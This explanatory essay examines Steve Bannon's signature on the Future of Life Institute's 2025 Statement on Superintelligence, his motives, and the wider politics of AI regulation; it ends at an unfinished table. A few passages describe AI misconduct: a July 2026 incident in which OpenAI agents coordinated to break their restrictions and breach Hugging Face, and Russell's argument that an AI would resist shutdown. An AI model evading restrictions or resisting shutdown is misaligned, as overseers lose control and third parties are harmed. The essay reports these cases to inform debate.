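# Steve Bannon's signature on the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

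## What the Statement on Superintelligence says and how it was put together

Steve Bannon was among the first signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence, a one-sentence appeal that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit, published on 22 October 2025. Bannon was Donald Trump's White House chief strategist in 2017 and now hosts *War Room*, a daily political broadcast. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. Several of the largest AI companies have said they intend to build it. Other signatories include the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Prince Harry.

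### The demand

The Future of Life Institute's thirty-word *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and sets two conditions for lifting it. Scientists must broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and there must also be "strong public buy-in".

The prohibition would apply to development, so a company could not build a superintelligence even if it kept the system in the laboratory. It is less clear how much ordinary research the prohibition would cover. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) described a ban on research that could lead to superintelligence, which would be very broad because a lot of everyday AI work might eventually lead there. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, read it more narrowly, as saying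 that nobody should, under anything like present conditions, take a step that has a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. On that reading, companies could keep building and selling ordinary AI. Someone would still have to estimate, before each large training run, how likely it was to produce superintelligence, and the Statement includes no method for doing so.

The signatories do not object to what they call AI tools, which are controllable systems for particular jobs in fields such as health, energy and education. A short preamble above the Statement opens with the health and prosperity that such tools may bring. It then describes the companies' plans for superintelligence and lists many worries, including economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties, national security and human extinction, any one of which could be a person's reason for signing.

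FLI has defined superintelligence, which it wants prohibited, in more than one way. The preamble describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the press release for the launch, requires only that it outperform all humans "at most cognitive tasks". (The release dates from October 2025, but FLI's page for it is now dated 27 March 2026.) A system might beat every living person at mathematics, programming and most other mental work but be unable to run a company or win a negotiation. It would be superintelligent under the press release but probably not under the preamble. The press release also omits "significantly", so a system only slightly better than the best humans would qualify. The prohibition would therefore apply sooner under the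 looser definition. The preamble's wording has the better claim to be what signatories agreed to, because it appears on the page they signed.

The Statement doesn't say how either condition would be judged. FLI did not specify who would decide that a scientific consensus existed, what share of scientists would be enough, or whether researchers who work for AI companies would count. Nor did it say whose public has to buy in or which government would impose the prohibition. Some of this was deliberate. According to TIME, FLI kept the text minimal to attract a broad and diverse set of signatories, and its co-founder Anthony Aguirre thinks meaningful change will need regulation as well. The preamble gives the purpose as creating "common knowledge" of opposition to a rush to superintelligence, meaning that people who object should learn how many others object and know that the others have learned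 it too. That purpose doesn't require a worked-out law, though critics have attacked the Statement for lacking one.

The signatories differ on how strong a measure they signed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in a comment for the press release that it "is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He described it as a demand for proper safeguards on something whose own developers see a real risk that it will wipe out humanity. The sentence he signed contains the word "prohibition", which is partly consistent with his description. Many countries forbid the sale of a new drug until its maker has shown that it is safe, and few people would call that a ban on medicine. But Russell's description fits only the first condition. The second requires public buy-in, so a superintelligence that every scientist thought safe would remain illegal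 for as long as the public did not want it. FLI, by contrast, has described the goal as a ban. Its president at the time, Max Tegmark, said in the same release that experts "want to ban it", and FLI's newsletter that month was titled *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

### The organiser

Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Aguirre, a cosmologist, founded FLI with three others in 2014 to work on extreme risks from technology, and the two still lead it. Elon Musk paid for its first research grant programme. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is by far FLI's largest donor, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*. He made a large unconditional gift in 2021. FLI takes no money from governments, Big Tech or companies trying to build human-level AI, and it says that Buterin has no part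 in its decisions.

Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Gift Backfires?* reports that Buterin gave FLI a holding of the cryptocurrency SHIB, assuming it could cash out only $10–25 million. FLI got about $500 million. Buterin now objects that FLI has moved from a plan covering biological, nuclear and AI risks to large-scale political and cultural campaigning about AI. The Statement is a clear example of that campaigning. FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants to other charities and $5.8 million on media and outreach. It did little fundraising that year and covered the shortfall from its endowment funds, so Buterin's gift probably paid for a good part of the work.

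Before the Statement, FLI published a letter in March 2023 asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* page lists 31,810 signatures. No major AI company paused, and Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop them.

### The signatories

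The new text has no expiry date and does not restrict existing models, but the bigger change was in who FLI asked to sign. Tegmark told the Associated Press that earlier arguments about AI risk had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds" and that the criticism had now gone mainstream. In *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, the agency's reporter, O'Brien (2025), described the presence of Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck as an attempt by the organisers to appeal to Trump's Make America Great Again movement, even as Trump's White House staff worked to reduce limits on AI. O'Brien does not quote anyone at FLI saying so, but this interpretation fits Tegmark's stated aim of stigmatising the race to superintelligence until "the U.S. government just steps in". Because that government was Trump's, a broadcaster from his own movement was probably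 more useful for this purpose than another professor.

FLI also gave Bannon a prominent place. Mowshowitz listed the ten names that appeared first on the Statement's front page, and Bannon was sixth, after three AI scientists and two businessmen. Beck came next, followed by Rice, a retired admiral and the former Democratic congressman Joe Crowley. The main groups are these:

| Group | Some of the names |
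|---|---|
| AI scientists | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell |
| Nobel laureates in other fields | Frank Wilczek (physics), Daron Acemoglu (economics) |
| Conservative media | Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck |
| Former officials and politicians | Susan Rice; Mike Mullen, once chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; Mary Robinson, former president of Ireland |
| Religious figures | The evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim; Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI |
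| Business | Steve Wozniak of Apple, Richard Branson of Virgin |
| Arts and celebrity | Stephen Fry, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex |
| AI company executives | Emad Mostaque, Peng Zhang |

According to FLI, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed. Tegmark wrote to the heads of all the major American developers but did not expect any of them to sign. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all signed a different one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit. That statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it did not call for a prohibition. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described FLI's signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, though nobody seems to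 have measured this.

The list of signatories grew fast and then almost stopped. CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern* reported more than 700 signatories at launch, and other coverage put the number above 800. FLI reported more than 15,000 by that evening and almost 65,000 by the end of October. On 26 July 2026 the Statement's site showed 71,390, of which 5,000 came from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō. The list had gained under 7,000 names in nine months, and the Ekō names may account for most of them.

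FLI's main website showed a much larger total beside the Statement, 134,015 signatures, in both February and June 2026, with no explanation of how it relates to the 71,390 count. Because the total was the same four months apart, it is unlikely to be a live count. The 71,390 figure is safer, and no more recent one has turned up.

### The poll

FLI had data on only one of the two conditions, public buy-in, and released a poll with the Statement to show that Americans had not bought in. The firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 US adults by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" that gave a third definition, systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across "virtually all" cognitive tasks. The description mentioned both enormous benefits and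 extreme risks. Respondents also read that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, which may have made some respondents more cautious.

FLI led with three results: only 5% supported what it called the status quo of fast, unregulated development, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 64% opposed building superhuman AI, either permanently or until there is proof that people can control it safely. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* split the last figure: 30% said never, and 34% said only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. (Transformer, a news site about AI, disclosed that FLI is a donor to its publisher.) So about a third of Americans held something close to the Statement's position, and nearly as many wanted a permanent prohibition. Both groups would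 support a prohibition today, but they would disagree about keeping it if scientists ever reached the consensus the Statement calls for.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the 5% chose the answer that the technology should be developed "as quickly as possible"; "unregulated" is FLI's description. A separate question asked about several approaches to AI development. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 39% of the people who knew least about current AI supported "unrestricted development". This group made up 15% of the sample, so its supporters alone come to nearly 6% of all adults, and total support must have been higher. Respondents could also support conflicting approaches. The 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% supported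 an immediate pause until safety is proven, so at least 37% supported both. The poll is good evidence that Americans want more caution, but weaker evidence about which policy they would choose.

Tegmark went further in the press release, saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". None of the poll's published results is about a race. He seems to have got the figure by subtracting the 5% who wanted superhuman AI developed as quickly as possible. Bryson Gillette classed 16% of adults as "bought in" on superhuman AI, a group made up of that 5% and about 11% who were content to have it developed through normal business processes, which for AI companies include competing with each other. Another 16% were "ambiguous", and the last few per cent fall outside all three of the firm's groups. Tegmark's claim is just about defensible if a race means going as fast as possible,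 since 95% did not ask for that. The poll supports a figure of 64% for opposition to building superintelligence under present conditions.

Opposition was higher among people who knew more about what current AI can do (72%) than among those who knew least (49%). The 64% who were opposed were politically similar to the country as a whole, while the smaller group who were content to see superhuman AI go ahead leaned Republican (47%).

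## Bannon's reasons for signing

Bannon published no explanation with his signature. FLI's press release quoted several signatories but not him. Dastin's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* reports that he did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. His reasons therefore have to be inferred from his broadcasts and interviews. Most of these are about AI companies in general, so they are better evidence of why he would sign something like the Statement than of what he thought of its wording.

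On the day of the launch, Bannon hosted Tegmark and Joe Allen, an AI critic who works on the show, on *War Room*. The episode was called "Revolt of the Luddites", after the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. It included three arguments for a prohibition: the step to superintelligence is irreversible, a rich fringe is pursuing it out of greed and a desire for power, and the public never agreed to it. The machine transcript mixes up the speakers, so it is hard to tell which of the three men made which argument. Most of the lines it gives to Allen are Tegmark's, and some that it gives to Tegmark are Allen's. Bannon's remarks on other occasions are more reliable evidence of his views, and they cover greed and consent much more fully than irreversibility.

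The argument that most directly supports a prohibition is that a mistake with superintelligence might be irreversible. With most technologies, people can correct a mistake after the product goes on sale. A carmaker, for example, can recall cars with faulty brakes. But a superintelligence might be able to stop people from switching it off. People couldn't then correct the mistake, so the prohibition would have to be in place before anyone built a superintelligence.

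Bannon has expressed similar concerns without explaining how the harm would happen. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that he spoke of the "bottomless pit abyss of the downside" at an event in Washington in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders, who spoke just before him, had warned that an AI more intelligent than people would escape human control. Bannon told the audience that Sanders had done "a great job of summarizing the risk", so he seems to accept the scientists' main worry.

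### The people building it

Bannon objects mostly to the people building AI. In a mid-2025 *War Room* broadcast quoted by Salon, he called the industry's leaders "the four horsemen of the apocalypse", though he named only three: Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. He said AI would be "the most fundamental radical transformation in all human history" and that the most irresponsible people were carrying it out. He thought they were doing it for money, for power and in the hope of living forever, and said "it must be stopped".

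This argument would have some force even if superintelligence were easy to control. Whoever owned it would have a large advantage over everyone else, so their character would matter a great deal. People who mainly want money or power also have a reason to run risks that fall mostly on others. Bannon also has a low opinion of the executives' judgement. On 6 November 2025, two weeks after the Statement came out, he told viewers that he "wouldn't trust these people to do anything" and that they were incompetent outside a very narrow area of technology. The clip is in Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector as “boy geniuses that are so*.

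Bannon relies largely on AI executives' predictions as evidence that a vast transformation is coming, even though he wouldn't trust those executives to do anything. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who also signed the Statement, told Salon that talk of superintelligence helps companies raise money and that many of the industry's warnings are effectively marketing, which would mean that Bannon was repeating that marketing.

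The marketing explanation seemed more plausible in 2025 than it does now. In September 2026, Shepard and Birnbaum report, Amodei promised to rein in development of the most advanced systems. One of his reasons was that AI agents from OpenAI had worked together in July to breach the website of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Promising to go slower doesn't usually attract investors. In any case, Bannon's two claims are compatible, because an engineer can be skilled enough to build a dangerous machine and still have poor judgement about whether to build it.

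### Self-government

Bannon was attacking technology billionaires before AI was his main theme. Inskeep (2025), in *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win*, interviewed him for NPR three days before Trump's second inauguration, where several of these billionaires were due to sit behind the new president. Bannon called them oligarchs. He was quarrelling with Musk over H-1B visas, which let employers bring in skilled foreign workers, and the published interview does not mention AI. But he was already making the objection he later applied to AI. He told Inskeep that the oligarchs of Silicon Valley "don't believe in the underlying tenets of self-governance", and he called what they do believe in "techno-feudalism".

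He didn't define the term, but he seems to have meant a society in which a few lords own what everyone else depends on and nobody can vote them out. Superintelligence fits that description fairly well. A handful of companies have decided to build something that would change everyone's life, and voters can't remove their boards. People couldn't opt out by declining to buy the product either, because someone who never used a superintelligence would still live in a world that contained one. This is probably the best version of the argument that the public never agreed, and it applies even if superintelligence isn't dangerous, as long as it is very important.

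During 2025, Bannon came to see the billionaires as more powerful. In January he told Inskeep that they had surrendered to Trump, and that Musk had some influence over the president but very little power. By November he was mocking the idea of "a new aristocracy for MAGA" and complaining that "we" had bet the economy on these people. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reported that in September 2026 he said Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore".

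A less flattering explanation is Bannon's rivalry with Musk. Salon pointed out that the two were already fighting for influence and that Bannon had called on Trump to nationalise Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. It suggested that AI might just be another part of that fight. The rivalry very likely made AI a more attractive subject for Bannon, but it can't be the only reason for his interest, because *War Room* already had an editor for transhumanism in 2023 and, by Bannon's own account, Musk only came to Trump's side in the spring of 2024.

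### Joe Allen

That editor was Allen, who wrote *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*, with a foreword by Bannon. The book opposes transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf quotes Allen's view that the AI companies are engaged in one of the most blasphemous endeavours possible. Allen argues that they first make an image of the human mind and then try to make something greater, "a de facto God". He calls himself a heterodox Christian and thinks that even a committed atheist should find this disturbing.

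Bannon's list of motives probably reflects Allen's influence, because it includes eternal life, a standard transhumanist ambition that a critic concerned only with monopolies would have no reason to mention. Bannon also seems to take the religious side more literally than Allen does. Allen told Salon that he did not think Bannon meant the four horsemen literally. But when Bannon called transhumanism a blasphemy of the Holy Spirit, Allen thought he meant it "in a much more literal sense than I would take it myself".

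Allen also thinks endorsements matter because, as he told Woolf, people look to politicians for social proof, meaning that they decide what to think partly by watching whom their leaders trust. Trump was signalling that the "tech oligarchs" would lead America to a golden age, and Allen thought that politicians who pointed out the dangers were sending the opposite signal to their own supporters. Bannon holds no office, but his signature could work the same way, since a *War Room* viewer who ignores computer scientists might still notice that Bannon agrees with them.

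### The fight over state AI laws

Bannon had acted on his distrust of the industry before the Statement existed. In the spring of 2025, House Republicans passed a budget bill, which Trump called the "One Big Beautiful Bill", with a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Blocking state laws through federal action in this way is called pre-emption. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of the moratorium's first Republican opponents.

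On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn agreed a compromise with Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main backer. The moratorium would last five years, and states could keep laws on child safety and on the use of a person's likeness. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes how the compromise failed. That night the legal research group LawAI produced an analysis showing that the text might not protect those laws, and on Monday advocacy groups took the analysis to Senate leaders.

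Bannon joined in that same Monday, after Mike Davis, a lawyer for Trump who runs the Article III Project, a conservative group, phoned him at 8 a.m. and asked to take over the first hour of *War Room*. Bannon told The Verge for *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* that this was a huge thing to ask. He disliked the moratorium, but the show's purpose was to get its audience to press Republicans into voting for the movement's agenda, and this provision was part of Trump's own bill. Davis went on the show, and Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban on state* reports that he urged viewers to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". Davis and Bannon reportedly also called Blackburn's office themselves.

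Late that night Blackburn abandoned the compromise and co-sponsored an amendment with the Democrat Maria Cantwell to remove the moratorium altogether. One reporter counted three likely Republican votes against Cruz, the most he could lose in a Senate with 53 Republicans. Then his support collapsed, and the amendment passed 99-1, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* records. The one senator who voted no was opposing every amendment on principle.

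Accounts differ on how much Bannon contributed to this. The Verge's news story, *Senate drops plan to ban state AI laws*, attributes the backlash that turned Blackburn primarily to Bannon and Davis. Transformer gives much of the credit to LawAI and the advocacy groups. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) attributes Blackburn's decision mainly to her support for Tennessee's AI laws and her long campaign for children's safety online. These accounts are fairly compatible. Blackburn already had reasons to oppose the moratorium, the legal analysis suggested that her deal did not protect what she cared about, and the calls made it harder for her to stand by the deal. Republican governors had also been objecting for days. Bannon did contribute, but his efforts probably would not have been enough without these other factors.

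The moratorium fight is also evidence of Bannon's motives, because it had very little to do with superintelligence. "You just can't let these tech bros not have any regulations for a decade," he told the Wall Street Journal that night, in a remark that Woolf quotes. He was objecting to companies being unaccountable, and the objection would apply even if they made nothing more dangerous than chatbots. Mowshowitz, who worries mainly about catastrophic risks from AI, wrote in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* that such risks seemed to have had essentially nothing to do with the opposition that killed the moratorium. Transformer's writer went further and bet that a moratorium only on state laws against extreme risks would have passed.

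Bannon continued to oppose the moratorium after signing the Statement. In November 2025 the Trump administration and technology lobbyists tried to put it into a defence spending bill. UnHerd (2025) named Bannon among the opponents, along with the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul and the Democratic governor of California, Gavin Newsom.

### Jobs and public money

That month Bannon also attacked the administration's plan to put billions of dollars into AI infrastructure. AlterNet's *Trump's former chief strategist now warns his agenda will 'crush the working*, relaying an ABC News report, quotes him calling AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind" and warning that it could "crush the working class". By May 2026 he had been warning Trump's supporters about lost jobs for more than a year.

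Lost jobs and concentrated power are closely connected. Workers have usually been able to get a share of what they produce because employers need them and they can refuse to work. An employer with a cheap superintelligence would need far fewer people, and those who remained would have little bargaining power. Feudal lords, by contrast, needed their serfs' labor. Bannon has not laid out the argument this way, but it would explain why he talks about both techno-feudalism and the working class.

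He also objects to how the industry gets its money. "I'm a capitalist," he said of AI on his show that November, and called what was happening "corporatism and crony capitalism". In September 2026, after Amodei, Altman and Musk had come out in favour of slowing down, he accused the AI chief executives of trying to turn a crisis to their advantage. He said they wanted "to socialize all the risk with the American people", including through bailouts, and keep the gains for themselves. Bannon was suspicious of a slowdown because the same people would still be in charge, whereas someone concerned only with safety would probably have welcomed it, at least as a start.

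Bannon also warned that Trump's doubling down on AI would cause major Republican losses in the 2026 midterm elections and the 2028 presidential election. He told ABC that history would remember Trump's movement for how it handled AI, even more than for "the age of Trump". He clearly thinks that opposing the AI companies is good politics, but that doesn't make his worry about workers insincere, since politicians often worry about their own supporters.

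### What he has asked for since

Bannon's later demands differ from the Statement's. In May 2026 he was one of more than 60 Trump allies who signed a letter to the president, organised by the conservative group Humans First. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the signatories wanted the government to test and approve the most powerful AI systems before release. They compared AI to nuclear systems and aviation, and wrote that powerful AI systems could, now or soon, help people design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. Bannon said that the letter "takes us next level".

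The letter was stronger than the Statement in one way, because it covered systems that companies were already building, and the Statement concerns a kind of AI that did not yet exist. But the letter would require approval only before a company deployed a system, whereas the Statement would forbid building a superintelligence at all. A person can consistently want both rules, though the letter would leave the decision to the federal government rather than to scientists and the public, as the Statement would.

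At a September 2026 event, Bannon said that legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while" and that he would prefer Trump to take executive action, but Trump had called fears of an AI catastrophe a hoax the day before. Bannon's preference is also odd given his complaint that a few men are deciding for everyone, since an executive order is one man's decision, although voters elected Trump.

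A licensing system would also need many officials to run it. In January 2025 Bannon told Inskeep that he wanted to "deconstruct the administrative state" and take down some of the regulatory apparatus. He may see no conflict. The letter's complaint is that "unelected elites", meaning the chief executives, are experimenting on the public, and critics of the administrative state say much the same about civil servants. Even so, he was asking for a powerful new regulator 16 months after praising Musk's plans to cut the existing ones.

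### Whether the two conditions would satisfy him

If scientists agreed that OpenAI could build a superintelligence that would always obey OpenAI, that would meet the Statement's condition of scientific consensus and prevent the loss of control that Sanders described. But Bannon would have more reason to complain about oligarchs, because a machine that reliably obeys its owner gives the owner more power than one that doesn't.

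The other condition, public buy-in, comes closer to what Bannon wants. It would give ordinary people a veto, which they could use if they feared for their jobs or distrusted Altman. But once they had agreed, the Statement would do nothing about who owned the system or got the profits, and they might agree because of promises that the companies later broke. Much of the damage to jobs could also come well before superintelligence, from cheap systems that do bookkeeping or customer service and little else. The Statement does not oppose such tools.

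Bannon's religious objection would still apply if both of the statement's conditions were met, since a safe and popular superintelligence would be no less blasphemous to him. When he told his viewers in 2025 that "it must be stopped", he gave no conditions under which it could resume. This suggests he may be closer to the 30% of Americans in FLI's poll who never want superhuman AI than to the statement he signed.

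## What the left, the right and the scientists each wanted

At least one of Bannon's fellow signatories seems to want superintelligence eventually. Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist at the Université de Montréal, wrote in FLI's launch release that "to safely advance toward superintelligence", researchers must first work out how to design AI systems that are fundamentally incapable of harming people. The release, by Hardin, quotes eleven signatories. Most worry about control, but they disagree about whether anyone should build even a safe superintelligence.

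### Losing control

Bengio said AI could harm people through malicious use or through misalignment, where a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. He thinks AI could surpass most individuals at most mental tasks within a few years, which would leave little time for the research he wants done first.

Stuart Russell has long used the example of a robot told to fetch coffee to explain why a misaligned system might be hard to stop. The robot can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so a clever enough robot has a reason to prevent that, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself. The same is true of almost any goal, and a superintelligence would be much better at protecting its goal than people would be at stopping it. Bannon talks of an abyss but doesn't give this explanation. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, shares the worry,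 though FLI's release does not quote him.

The argument identifies a reason for a capable system to resist people, but it doesn't show that training could never remove the tendency. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents is some evidence that the problem is real. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, more than 1,000 agents got onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. One of the messages read "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." That agent was apparently willing to sacrifice itself, so the incident is better evidence for the general claim that AI systems may get round human limits to finish a task than for the specific claim about survival.

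Bengio also wants the public to have a much stronger say in these decisions, and Bannon similarly complains that nobody asked them. But convincing proof that superintelligence is safe would resolve most of the scientists' objection and little of Bannon's.

### Faith and national security

The evangelical signatories gave milder reasons than Bannon's religious ones. Johnnie Moore, of the Congress of Christian Leaders, called the creation of superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral" but did not say what made it immoral. Walter Kim, of the National Association of Evangelicals, objected to a race "without clear and morally informed parameters", which leaves room for a superintelligence built slowly and within such limits. Both men praised AI that cures disease or relieves suffering, and neither accused the companies, as Joe Allen does, of trying to make a god. They may have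 held back for a mixed audience. Paolo Benanti, the Franciscan friar who advises the Pope on AI, signed, but the release does not quote him.

FLI's list of dangers includes the "erosion of dignity", which is probably where the religious signatories agree most easily. The concern is roughly that people have a worth that doesn't depend on how useful they are, and that a society that no longer needed them might stop respecting it. Proving that a superintelligence was controllable would not address this concern.

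The two best-known security figures, Susan Rice and Mike Mullen, gave no reasons in the release, but two less famous ones did. Jon Wolfsthal, a nuclear weapons specialist who served on Barack Obama's National Security Council, wrote that until developers and their funders know that such a technology cannot escape human control, "it must not be unleashed". Taken literally, this would allow a company to build the system and keep it locked up, which the Statement would not allow. But Wolfsthal was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI about as capable as people, so in that respect his restriction would apply earlier than the Statement's.

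Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, thought it prudent to listen when researchers warn of extinction and "tech leaders build doomsday bunkers". This partly answers Daron Acemoglu's suggestion that the industry's warnings are marketing, because tech leaders would have less reason to spend money on private bunkers if they didn't believe the warnings, though rich people might want bunkers for other reasons. Beall also said unsafe superintelligence could be the "ultimate expression of human hubris", which sounds more like *War Room* than the other security arguments do.

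### Consent, jobs and advertising

The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt hardly discussed superintelligence in the Statement's sense. He asked whether AI needed to "groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies" and make a fortune from advertising, and said this was what big technology companies really meant by "superintelligence". Bannon would probably agree with him about the companies. But a system much less intelligent than a person can do all of those things, so the prohibition both men signed would not stop it.

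Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, wrote about human rights, inequality and "the very foundations of our common humanity". FLI's Anthony Aguirre made the argument from consent most directly, saying that the companies wanted AI "designed to replace people" and that none of them had asked humanity if this was OK. His argument is close to Bannon's argument about self-government, but it leaves out Bannon's references to feudalism.

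Moore, the actor Stephen Fry and the historian Yuval Noah Harari all added that superintelligence was unnecessary, because controllable AI tools could provide the benefits. If such tools can cure most diseases, a prohibition would do very little harm. But some cures may need a system that outperforms good scientists at almost all of their work. None of the three discussed that case, in which a prohibition would lead to preventable deaths and somebody would have to weigh them against the danger.

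The right was divided too. In January 2026 the journalist Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell told Bannon on *War Room* that three groups were competing for Trump's attention with the accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. Populists wanted to protect jobs, national security conservatives worried about Chinese influence, and pro-family groups worried about suicides and deepfake pornography. *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon* (Perrotta, 2026) quotes Bannon calling the dispute "by far the most vicious and probably most important fight I've seen in Washington". None of the three groups, as Mitchell described them, was mainly concerned about losing control of a superintelligence.

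### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI's next text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), covered much more of these people's worries, with 33 principles on subjects from child safety to monopolies. A coalition drafted it at several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it, on 26–28 January according to FLI's copy. FLI published it on 4 March. The Verge's account, *Pro human ai declaration fli* (2026), describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting next to union representatives, and progressives who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president in the same room as Trump-supporting broadcasters.

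The organisers deliberately excluded leading industry figures such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk, FLI's Emilia Javorsky explained in Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*. They invited unions, religious groups and civil-society organisations instead. The exclusion evidently didn't last for everyone in the industry, because the Declaration's website now lists Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later ran Microsoft's AI business, among its four leading signatories.

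The other three are Bengio, Bannon and Rice. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the launch release, also lists Moore, Kim, Russell and Glenn Beck, who had all signed the Statement. The new names include the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation. The organisations included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. The website now lists 908 people and 313 organisations.

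The Declaration repeats the prohibition and both conditions, with one small change that weakens the first condition, perhaps unintentionally. The Statement requires scientific consensus that superintelligence "will be done" safely and controllably, while the Declaration requires consensus only that it "can be done" that way. If scientists agreed that a safe design exists but doubted that a particular company would use it, the Declaration's first condition would be met but the Statement's would not.

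The rest of the Declaration matches Bannon's views better than the Statement did. It opposes AI monopolies, government bailouts for AI companies and legal personhood for AI systems, and it supports criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. In terms Allen might have used, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families".

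FLI also published a new poll of 1,004 likely voters, in which 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proves it safe. The figure in the 2025 poll was 64%, but the questions and samples were different, so the increase isn't good evidence that opinion changed.

### Sanders and Bannon in Washington

On 15 September 2026 FLI held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, where Sanders and then Bannon spoke to several hundred people. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) quotes Sanders as saying, "When you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes." He warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs and make it harder for young people to find work. According to Curi, he also said Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties and challenged AI executives to stop funding campaigns against candidates who favour serious limits on AI.

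Bannon agreed with Sanders about the danger and about the oligarchs, a word that Sanders uses at least as often as Bannon does. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) pointed out that they were already on the same side over data centres. Earlier in the year, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a moratorium on building them, in a bill that cites the Statement. But *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (Javaid and Huo, 2026) described the two men's policy proposals as "far apart". On China, Sanders wanted a treaty and Bannon wanted to cut the country off from American technology. They also disagreed about whether Congress or the president should act at home.

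Working together has drawbacks for both sides. A progressive who shares a stage with Bannon makes him look more respectable to people who might otherwise ignore him, including on subjects unrelated to AI. A conservative who works with FLI gives a populist cause to an organisation funded largely by Vitalik Buterin's cryptocurrency gift. Sanders defended the alliance by saying that regulating AI was neither a progressive issue nor a conservative one, but "as American as apple pie". That is a fair defence of agreeing on a goal, and the Assembly's speakers did mostly agree that the country needed stronger safeguards, but it is less useful when the allies have to choose a law.

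The Declaration avoided some of those choices by staying vague. It says that the prosperity AI creates "should be shared broadly" but not how. Sanders proposes a public fund paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, an idea some of the conservative signatories would probably hate. The Tech Institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, appears on FLI's list of supporters, but its own statement endorses only "the spirit" of the principles. The statement also demands stronger labour rights and more collective bargaining, neither of which is in the Declaration, and says that nobody should concede that AI adoption is inevitable.

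### A law or an order

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled their bill eight days after the Assembly. It goes well beyond the Statement:

| | The Statement | The Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
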